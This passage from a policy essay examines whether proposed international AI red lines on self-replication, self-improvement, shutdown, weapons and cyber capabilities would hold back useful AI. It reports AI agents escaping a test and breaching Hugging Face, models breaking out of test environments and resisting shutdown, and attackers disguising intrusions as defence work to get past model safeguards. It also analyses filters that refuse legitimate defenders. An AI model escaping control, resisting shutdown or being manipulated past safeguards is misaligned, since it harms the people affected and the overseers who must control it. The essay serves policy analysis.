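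Access can also come with political conditions. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, describes Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, computing power and critical minerals that admits only countries aligned with Washington. In July 2026, China launched a rival cooperation body aimed at developing countries. Schoemaker argues that states without a frontier laboratory end up choosing which bloc's system to legitimise, when they might have shaped one of their own. If a red-lines treaty punished violations by cutting off chips, the countries that control the supply would have most of the power to enforce it, and they could be slow to use that power against themselves or their allies.

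### Whether prohibitions would freeze the ranking

Pakistan came closest to saying that safety rules would shut latecomers out. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that existing divides would grow and "a safety agenda would turn into a strategy of technological exclusion". This wording is a news agency's paraphrase in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), and it seems to omit a condition. Dar probably meant that a safety agenda would become exclusion if a few states ran it. He next said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

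Dar did not explain how this would happen, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Somebody has to judge which AI systems are safe, and the countries with frontier laboratories have most of the expertise, so they would supply most of the judges. Those judges might accept their own countries' existing systems as responsibly managed but treat a newcomer's attempt to build the same thing as a danger. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons.

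This is an argument against grandfathering, and most of it would not apply to a ban that bound every state. Such a ban could still be enforced unequally, for example if a latecomer had to pass an audit that only foreign experts could carry out. Dar himself asked for "guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks" and wanted governments to negotiate them in UN forums open to all. He also accepted the central premise of the shared-exposure reply.

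Governments rarely go even as far as Pakistan did. Wagner and Briceño complained about who writes the rules, Lula about unregulated companies, and Fu about monopoly and exclusive alliances. Kratsios still has the bluntest official version, which he gave in New Delhi, and he speaks for the country that leads in AI. That is a reason to be suspicious of the claim when others make it on behalf of developing countries, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. Latecomers have no frontier laboratory that a red line would close today, and there is no draft treaty for them to object to. They might well object to one with inspections and penalties.

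Guterres argues the opposite, that delay protects the leading countries. He said in Geneva that computing power, data and talent were concentrated in a few companies and countries, and that "the longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets". He added that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one. Uribe Terán likewise argues that the split between American and European regulation fragments AI governance, and that developing countries risk being marginalised because they have less infrastructure and technical capacity to cope with it. Without common rules, the countries that own the chips and models set the terms through export licences, contracts and alliances, and each small state must bargain alone.

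The argument from delay is a good argument for common rules in general, but it gives only limited support to red lines. Common rules would reduce the leading powers' dominance only if they also gave other countries votes, money or computing power, and a treaty could ban things such as self-replicating systems without providing any of these. The argument therefore supports a package, such as red lines together with the fund Guterres wants.

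Some supporters of limits treat concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries needed to cooperate against catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban seems unlikely to hold back the economies of countries trying to catch up. A limit on AI systems that improve themselves could hold them back far more, because it might close off their fastest way to catch up.

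### What the votes can show

The UN's recent votes on AI give some idea of how widely governments share these positions, though none of the texts was a treaty on red lines. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the UN's main bloc of developing countries and China, said their "full inclusion" in AI governance was key. He warned that the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, especially help with building technical capacity. The consensus shows only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote on creating a forum for discussion.

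The United States stopped going along with this in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China and Russia voted in favour, as did many developing countries and America's allies in Europe and Asia. The vote shows how isolated Washington was on a UN role in assessing AI, although 72 of the 193 member states neither voted nor abstained. It is not evidence of how countries view prohibitions, because the panel cannot impose any.

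A resolution of December 2025 came much closer to a red line. The General Assembly demanded that people keep control of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, and the Global Call's campaign lists nuclear launch decisions among its examples of red lines. The resolution passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

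States without nuclear weapons supplied nearly all the votes for this limit, and most of the countries it would have constrained voted against it. The supporters would hardly have voted this way if they had thought the limit would keep them behind. This is the best evidence from a vote that latecomers do not see every AI prohibition that way. But the text required almost nothing of them, since they have no nuclear arsenals to automate. They might vote differently on a limit that affected software they hoped to build or sell.

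The vote most relevant to monopoly came in November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. The text stresses the need to keep AI from becoming the monopoly of a few companies and states, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

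Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, citing a UN press release. The article gives the same number for a trade resolution, so it may have mixed up the two votes. Whichever figure is right, well under half of the UN's members supported the draft.

The explanations that delegates gave had little to do with whether AI should have limits:

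- **United States:** it objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- **European Union:** Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy.
- **Canada, Australia and New Zealand:** their objections were mainly procedural.
- **Mexico:** it voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.
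- **Zambia:** it abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on technology sharing and development aid, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Some opponents may have preferred arguing about procedure to openly defending their technological lead. But the sponsor probably mattered too. Vedomosti notes that 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution in 2024 that also called for helping developing countries gain access to AI. The fall from 140 to 79 therefore doesn't show that countries lost interest in access.

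Countries that oppose a monopoly on AI do not necessarily support prohibitions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea sponsored the draft with Russia. Russia and North Korea had voted against the text on nuclear command a year earlier. They also opposed a December 2025 resolution that only arranged informal talks on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, with Belarus and Nicaragua abstaining. The United States also opposed it because it risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia has said that it sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, though it wants other countries to share civilian technology more widely.

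## Whether useful AI needs to cross the loss-of-control lines

Three of the proposed red lines, on self-replication, self-improvement and shutdown, are meant to prevent loss of control. What each would forbid depends on a few words in the text. The American speeches and the UN votes don't show how much useful AI the red lines would forbid.

### The narrowness reply in full

The narrowness reply is that a ban on uncontrollable AI systems would take away nothing buyers want, because what a system does is separate from whether people can control it. Customers pay for a diagnosis, a translation or a working program, and a system that might spread to other machines without permission is worth no more to them. A hospital that buys diagnostic software wants to be able to turn it off. The Global Call for AI Red Lines presents red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation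 to continue".

In *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, Stuart Russell supports the reply by comparing AI to nuclear power. He says that the nuclear industry did not build plants until it had some idea how to stop them exploding, and that AI companies should also choose a technology with safety built in from the start. A reactor's electricity and its danger come from the same chain reaction, so regulators require operators to control the reaction rather than banning it. By analogy, this suggests a red line that forbids uncontrolled self-improvement but allows the controlled kind.

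Russell's claim that economic benefit does not require uncontrollable AI can mean either that the best AI allowed under the red lines would be very valuable, or that it would be almost as valuable as the best AI without them. Only the second, stronger claim answers the innovation objection. His example of medical diagnosis supports the weaker one. But in a written statement to the US Senate in December 2023, Russell also discussed the economic value of artificial general intelligence if "handled well". If that value is large, a line that delays such systems gives up real economic benefit, even on his own view.

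Other defences of the lines provide little evidence about W − V. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Rights Chief Calls For Tighter AI Rules To Avoid 'existential Risks'*, Volker Türk rejected the argument that safety protections slow innovation, on the grounds that nobody should have to give up human rights for progress. That is a reason to accept some loss of innovation, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a data scientist who supports the campaign, cites OECD analysts who think that limits can encourage innovation by building public trust. This is plausible, but the interview includes no measurements.

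At least one leading developer accepts the principle behind the reply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than surrender people's control over their future. The paper also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so OpenAI and the campaign could still disagree about almost every actual limit.

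### Self-replication

The campaign's line covers systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorization, and ordinary cloud software already does something similar. When demand for a chatbot rises, the operator's scheduling software loads the same model onto more chips, then removes the extra copies when demand falls. Nobody approves each copy, but an engineer has set the rule and the maximum number of copies in advance.

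On a loose reading, that rule counts as authorization, and in any case the scheduler, not the model, does the copying. On a strict reading, each copy would need its own approval. The IDAIS wording also requires human "assistance", so read literally it could make the routine operation of any popular chatbot unlawful. Negotiators probably wouldn't intend this, and they could avoid it by stating that a rule set in advance is enough.

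Agents that launch other agents come closer to the line because the model itself decides to start them. A coding agent with a large job might start twenty more agents, all running the same model, and give each a part of the work. The model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the developer's servers, and only the number of sessions grows. Requiring a person to approve every launch would remove most of the benefit, since customers use such agents to save their own attention. Limits on the number of agents, their running time and their spending would preserve the benefit, as long as the agents could not raise the limits themselves.

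Safety tests also need systems to attempt replication. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into smaller tasks, such as acquiring computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on another machine and keeping it running. Models of the time managed many of the tasks, but the institute did not consider them a credible threat overall. A badly drafted red line would prohibit these tests, even though they are useful and take place in controlled environments. A ban on developing "capable" systems could even discourage testing, because only careful developers would produce evidence of their own offence. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* (2023) lists voluntary commitments, coordinated by the White House, under which companies test whether models can "self-replicate", and such a ban would conflict with them.

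The word "capable" causes most of the difficulty, since many agents could copy themselves if they had access to their own weights and a spare machine, but not otherwise. The ability depends on a model's permissions as well as its skill. A workable line could forbid developers from letting a system run copies outside its operator's control. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses a looser phrase, "unauthorized self-replication", which covers only the act of copying. All three activities would be lawful under it, but a regulator could not step in until a system had copied itself.

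Company rules support a red line on self-replication less than the campaign suggests. Its FAQ says that developers have started to apply lines on AI behaviour in their safety frameworks, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists autonomous replication only as a research category, for which the company was still developing tests. Segerie, the campaign's lead organiser, wrote in autumn 2025 that systems were not yet capable of replicating at full scale on the internet. Agents have improved since, but it is still hard to name a product whose value depends on spreading beyond its operator's control. The reply that the red lines are narrow holds well for self-replication, provided that the text allows advance approval and protects testing.

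### Termination

The termination line requires that people can immediately shut down a system they have lost control of. Few customers would object to this, but what shutting a system down involves is not always obvious.

An agent may run partly on its developer's servers and partly on a customer's, hold passwords for several services, and leave tasks scheduled for the following week. If the developer stops the underlying model, the agent can no longer plan, but a script it wrote earlier may keep sending payments. To shut it down fully, operators would have to stop the model, cancel the passwords and remove the scheduled tasks, so they need a record of all of them. Cloud systems also restart failed components automatically to keep services reliable, which can undo a shutdown unless engineers give the stop order priority. Under a loose reading of a shutdown requirement, a developer complies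 if it can stop the model and cut off its access within a set time. A strict reading would also require proof that every process the agent ever started had ended, which may be impossible when other companies run some of them.

CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) partly addresses this gap. It asks governments to build an international capacity to respond to serious incidents, including "appropriate shutdown mechanisms". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

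"Immediate" shutdown is a poor standard for some physical equipment. A system that balances a power grid should hand over control to a person or a simpler controller before it stops, and a rule that forbade the handover would make people less safe. Developers also need to be able to stop one agent at a time. If the only switch cuts off every customer, including hospitals, the operator will hesitate to use it.

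The text would have to define who must be able to stop a downloaded model. The owner of a computer can switch off the copy on it, but the developer cannot. If the developer must be able to stop every copy, nobody may publish the weights of a capable model. If it is enough for owners to be able to stop their own copies, almost every downloaded model complies until it copies itself to a machine its owner does not control, so the termination line would add little to the self-replication line. The reply that the red lines are narrow is therefore right about models that run on a developer's own servers, but right about open-weight models only if owners' control over their own copies is enough.

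### Self-improvement

The self-improvement line comes much closer to what AI companies do every day. Ya Libnan's *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, with people directing and reviewing the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

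OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders had warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

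Whether the campaign's line permits this depends on what "significantly improving themselves" and "without explicit human authorization" mean. A system that leads a quarter of the work on its successor could well count as significantly improving it. But a developer might argue that Claude is not improving itself when it helps build the next Claude, because the successor is a different model. The IDAIS text rules out this defence because it also covers successors.

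OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers one way to measure significance. It treats self-improvement as critical if, among other tests, a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. The share of research that AI leads can be roughly compared with this threshold. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in no time at all and people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

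1 / (1 − s).

If s is 26 per cent, the speed-up factor is about 1.35; a fivefold speed-up would require s to be 80 per cent. The estimate could be too low, because Claude also helps people with work it does not lead, or too high, because experiments take time whoever designs them. Even so, a red line set at OpenAI's threshold would probably leave today's practice lawful, while one that covered any large AI contribution would forbid it.

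OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing common limits on a different measure, perplexity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Regulators could compare a model with its predecessor on the same text. But perplexity might not reflect gains from better tools or from agents working together, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

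Current practice seems less likely to cross the line on authorization. Ya Libnan notes that people still set the objectives, supply the computing power, authorize training and decide on release, and that OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) distinguishes AI that researchers use as a tool from a system that improves its own next versions by itself. If the line covers only the second kind, it forbids little that companies do now, but it could forbid much of what they hope to do soon, since Pachocki expects AI to help drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

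Some campaigners now want a limit on recursive self-improvement that would apply even if a laboratory authorized every step. The *Statement on RSI 2026* asks governments to limit it "until it can be done safely", with a common threshold that independent experts verify and safety requirements that also apply inside companies. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, makes a similar demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation.

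This limit works more like a condition than a ban. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer that finds a specified capability in a model must have specified safeguards in place, or delay its work until they are ready. OpenAI's November proposal has the same form and would first require developers to show that they can monitor their models. A conditional limit would permanently block less work than a ban, but the delay could be long if nobody knows how to meet the condition.

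The reply that red lines are too narrow to block useful AI is weakest for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework lists self-improvement among the dual-use capabilities from which the company expects some of AI's most transformative benefits. Faster AI research could lead to better products of almost every kind, but campaigners for red lines worry about that same speed. If the benefit and the danger both come from research moving faster than people can follow, removing the danger means losing some of the benefit.

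### One overnight run, four verdicts

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a laboratory runs 2,000 agents from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Each agent changes the training code, trains a small model to test the change, and keeps the change if the model learns faster. At the start of the month, the head of research signed one general approval for up to 2,000 agents on a particular group of chips. Nobody looks at individual changes overnight.

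| Wording | Is the run lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, which requires approval and assistance | No | Nobody assists the agents overnight, and a better successor counts as self-improvement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, if each change needs approval | No, if the changes are significant | The monthly signature does not mention any particular change |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, if one approval can cover a project | Yes | The signature covers the agents, the chips and the period |
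| CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, who want a limit until self-improvement is safe | Only below the threshold | The laboratory's own approval cannot lift the limit |

Whether the changes are significant depends on how long a period the regulator measures. A 5 per cent cut in the computing power needed to train a given model looks minor if it comes from one night's work. After thirty such nights, the laboratory would need only about 21 per cent of the original amount (0.95³⁰). Real gains would probably shrink as the agents used up the easy ideas, but if the rule applied to each night separately, a regulator could still miss a large improvement over the month.

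A better rule would let one approval cover many changes within set limits. The approval could set an end date, a maximum amount of computing power and a maximum total improvement, and forbid the agents to change their own permissions or monitoring. A person would then review the changes before the laboratory used them in a large training run. OpenAI already does something comparable. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that the company writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before major runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that such measures have real drawbacks.

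Review time grows with the agents' output. If the agents keep 600 changes and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, one night's work takes 100 hours to check. The laboratory could hire more reviewers, check a sample, or let another AI system do the checking. Hiring reviewers would use up part of the time saved, and under the other two options someone would sign off on changes that no person had checked. So a strict authorization rule does restrict useful research, even when everyone involved acts responsibly.

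Outsiders would also have to check that the approvals were genuine. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. That seems realistic for a company that keeps records and lets auditors in. A hidden project is harder to check, and Brakel wants governments to invest more in verification hardware.

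### Research exemptions

An exemption for research would allow the RepliBench tests and similar work. Without one, the lines would block some of the research needed to enforce them. For example, researchers who study whether models resist shutdown need models that sometimes resist it, and they may have to train one to misbehave on purpose.

But almost everything a frontier developer does before a release is research, including the overnight run in the example and the training of a system that might later escape control. A general exemption for research would barely weaken the red line on self-replication, because a copy that spreads across the internet has left the laboratory. It would remove almost all of the restriction on self-improvement, which can happen entirely inside one company. Altman made a related point when he said that the industry's older safety frameworks focused mainly on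 the deployment of finished models and too little on what happens during development.

An exemption could instead depend on containment. Researchers would use isolated machines without real passwords or money, tell an outside body what they were testing, and delete dangerous models afterwards. Containment can fail, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when models broke out of their testing environments, so the exemption would also need independent inspection. If regulators gave it only to laboratories with a long track record, newcomers could not lawfully do the research they needed to establish their own.

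With such an exemption, the self-replication line would burden developers of useful AI very little. The termination line would require some engineering work, and would do serious damage only if developers had to control every downloaded copy. A containment exemption helps much less with the self-improvement line, because the code from the overnight run is useful only once the laboratory uses it to train its next model. The narrowness reply holds for that line if one bounded approval can cover a whole project, but fails if people must approve every step or if governments forbid the work until someone proves it safe. Proponents of the stricter version have to argue that the danger justifies the loss.

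## Whether useful AI needs to cross the weapons and cyber lines

No company sells nerve agents or engineered pathogens as an AI product, and nobody in the debate over red lines defends making them. If the weapons and cyber lines hold back useful work, they do so by restricting dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A chemist has to know what makes a molecule poisonous to avoid making a poison, and a programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it.

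### Acts, outputs and capabilities

A ban on an act would prohibit using AI to make a weapon. A ban on an output would prohibit a system from giving anyone instructions for making one. A ban on a capability would prohibit any system that is able to help make one, even if it never does.

A ban on the act of making a weapon barely restricts useful work, because a vaccine researcher is not making one. Existing treaties take this approach. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine or research, and the Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar exception for peaceful uses. So waterworks can lawfully disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The drawback is that investigators have to establish what someone intended, often after the harm is done.

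A ban on outputs blocks more legitimate uses. Regulators can test compliance before release by asking the system dangerous questions, but the system cannot determine why a person is asking. An explanation of how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals could go to a poisoner or to a doctor who injects the toxin to treat muscle spasms. A developer that faces penalties for prohibited answers will make its system refuse some doctors too.

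Banning the capability itself would hold back useful AI the most. A model that has learned enough biology to design a vaccine has probably learned much that would help someone make a pathogen, so the developer would have to remove that knowledge, and even carefully vetted, honest users would lose access to it. But the ban would also protect much better against misuse, because a criminal who tricks a filter, or steals a model and strips out its safeguards, still can't extract an ability the model lacks.

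Red lines that protect more therefore also tend to hold back more useful AI, which is a problem for the reply that red lines are narrow. That reply is easiest to defend for a ban on the act itself, which does the least to stop a determined attacker.

### What biology and chemistry need

Vaccine developers try to predict which mutations will help a virus evade antibodies, so that a vaccine also works against the next variant. Someone could use the same predictions to choose mutations for a more dangerous strain. Makers of live vaccines, which contain a weakened virus, need to know which genes make the virus harmful before they can disable those genes.

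In toxicology, the useful and dangerous capabilities overlap almost completely. Drug developers use AI to predict which candidate molecules are toxic and discard them. For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and producing a nerve agent takes materials and skills that a list of molecules does not supply. But a capability line strict enough to forbid that model would also forbid the toxicity predictions that help keep dangerous drugs out of clinical trials.

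Protein design raises a similar problem. A protein that neutralises snake venom has to fit the shape of the toxin, so the design software must represent the toxin accurately. A filter that blocked every request about toxins would therefore block work on antivenoms. Other useful research needs only general skill in molecular biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with features like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that Amodei described the finding as preliminary. Amodei warned the Security Council about bioterrorists the same day.

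Some developers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of their models' training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its model Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Brixi and colleagues (2025) found in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model performed poorly on those viruses. Its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were close to random guessing. It still did well on other tasks, such as judging which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful.

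This gives some support to the narrowness reply, because the loss fell mostly on the excluded subject. Cancer geneticists could still use Evo 2 as before, but vaccine researchers lost a tool for the viruses they work on. Excluding training data also suits a specialised model better than a general chatbot, which learns virology from textbooks, news articles and scientific papers that mix harmless and dangerous facts. Because Evo 2's weights are open, other people can also train it on the missing viruses later.

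Developers of general-purpose models mostly leave hazardous knowledge in the models and restrict access to it. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* notes that in 2025 companies' own assessments rated the biological misuse potential of their newest models from medium (Anthropic) to high (OpenAI). Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

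That admission would matter a great deal under some of the proposed red lines. The IDAIS statement from Beijing would forbid systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The admission might be enough to make Mythos 5 unlawful if regulators judged the model without its safeguards. If they judged the product that customers can reach, the model could stay on sale for as long as the safeguards worked. The campaign's wording also doesn't settle which of the two regulators should judge. How much the red lines would hold back biology depends largely on that choice, because general-purpose models are likely to keep improving at biology even if their developers don't want them to help with weapons.

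### Why finding flaws serves both sides

A defender who checks a program for security flaws reads the code or feeds it unusual inputs until something breaks. She then writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, to confirm that the flaw is real and see how serious it is. Finally, she writes a fix and sends it to everyone who uses the software. An attacker does the same work until the exploit works, then uses it on somebody else's computer.

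Defenders differ from attackers in whether they have permission and what they do next, and a request to find a flaw shows neither. Even a repair can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack machines whose owners have not yet installed the update. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have tricked models by presenting intrusions as legitimate defence work. So a company that relaxes its filter for anyone who claims to be a defender will also help some attackers.

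One of the campaign's tests for a forbidden cyber capability is whether a model finds flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The result depends partly on who gets the model first. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. If defenders have it for three months before anyone else and repair 900 of them, an attacker who then gets it can exploit only the remaining 100. If both sides get it on the same day, the attacker can exploit all 1,000 until defenders repair them. A red line based only on the model's skill would apply equally to both releases.

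OpenAI restricted access to such a capability when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Under the company's framework, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The rollout began two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

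A model with those abilities would almost certainly violate the IDAIS cyber line, which forbids the ability itself. Enforcing that line would also deprive customers of everything else Astra can do, since a developer cannot easily separate skill at finding flaws from skill at writing good code. Under the campaign's line, OpenAI could argue that its restrictions make the release controlled. The release shows that a company can sell the rest of a model while holding back its most dangerous cyber functions. It is weaker evidence that the restrictions have few drawbacks, because security teams outside the chosen group have to work without those functions.

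### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open-weight models, ran into such restrictions in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped a test broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

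Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept attack data and credentials inside the company.

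Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, described the episode to the Security Council on 23 September. The Indian Express reports that he said the company relied on the Chinese model because it was less restricted than comparable American tools. He called "asymmetry of powerful AI" the biggest risk, according to The Next Web's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). By this he meant that attackers and defenders do not have the same tools, and that a few companies and countries are far ahead of the rest.

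In July, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote more broadly that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as quoted in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). He said the guardrails had impaired defensive security.

The incident is good evidence that filters can block defenders when they most need help. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack. It also has a commercial interest in open-weight models. The incident didn't involve a red line, because the campaign's cyber line concerns the release of offensive agents and Hugging Face was reading logs. The filters that blocked the company were American developers' own,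 although a ban on dangerous outputs would push every developer to install similar ones.

Sacks objects to rules that bind only American companies. An international red line would also bind Z.ai, so American developers would no longer lose customers to a less restricted Chinese rival. But a badly drafted international ban on outputs could harm defenders more than a national one. Under such a ban, Hugging Face might have found no capable model to read its logs.

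OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme within a week of the disclosure. CNA quotes two analysts on what should follow. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, of the investment firm Robert W. Baird, opposed simply removing the safeguards and wanted "controlled capability allocation", in which different users get different abilities. These positions are compatible, and both suggest that a developer should consider the user as well as the request.

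### Screening 10,000 requests

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 people each send a model one request about software security, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. It stops 9 attackers and misses 1, but it also blocks about 200 legitimate users, or about 22 for every attacker it stops.

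The filter is fairly accurate, but attackers are rare. If p is the share of requests that are malicious, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, the number of legitimate users refused per attacker stopped is

f(1 − p) / (dp).

With 1 attacker in 10,000 users instead of 10, the figure rises from 22 to 222.

The filter would affect a professional more than these figures suggest. If each request independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusal, someone who sends 100 requests in a day has an 87 per cent chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Incident responders would probably be refused even more often, because their requests contain real attack code.

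Now suppose the developer offers vetted access. It checks the identity and purpose of professional users and lets those who pass skip the filter. If 80 per cent of legitimate users pass, the filter still applies to the other 1,998 and refuses about 40 of them. The result also depends on whether an attacker gets through the vetting, for example with a stolen account.

| Arrangement | Legitimate users refused | Attackers stopped | Attackers let through | Refused per attacker stopped |
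|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for everyone | 200 | 9 | 1 | 22 |
| Vetted access, no attacker passes the vetting | 40 | 9 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Vetted access, 1 of the 10 attackers passes | 40 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Vetting cuts the refusals by four-fifths in both cases, but a single attacker who passes it nearly doubles the expected number of successes. That attacker would also have an unfiltered model. Developers would need to keep monitoring vetted accounts, and they might still withhold a few functions from everyone.

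Whether stopping one attacker justifies 22 refusals to honest users depends on what the attacker would have done. If one malicious request in biology could lead to a pandemic, stopping it may justify turning away even 222 researchers. Most cyberattacks do far less damage, and attackers have alternatives. If half of the 9 attackers the filter stopped switched to an unrestricted model, the filter would have prevented only 4.5 attacks, with 44 refusals for each. Honest users can switch as well, as Hugging Face did, so a refusal may delay their work rather than prevent it. This favours strict filters for a narrow set of biological requests, and vetted access for most security work.

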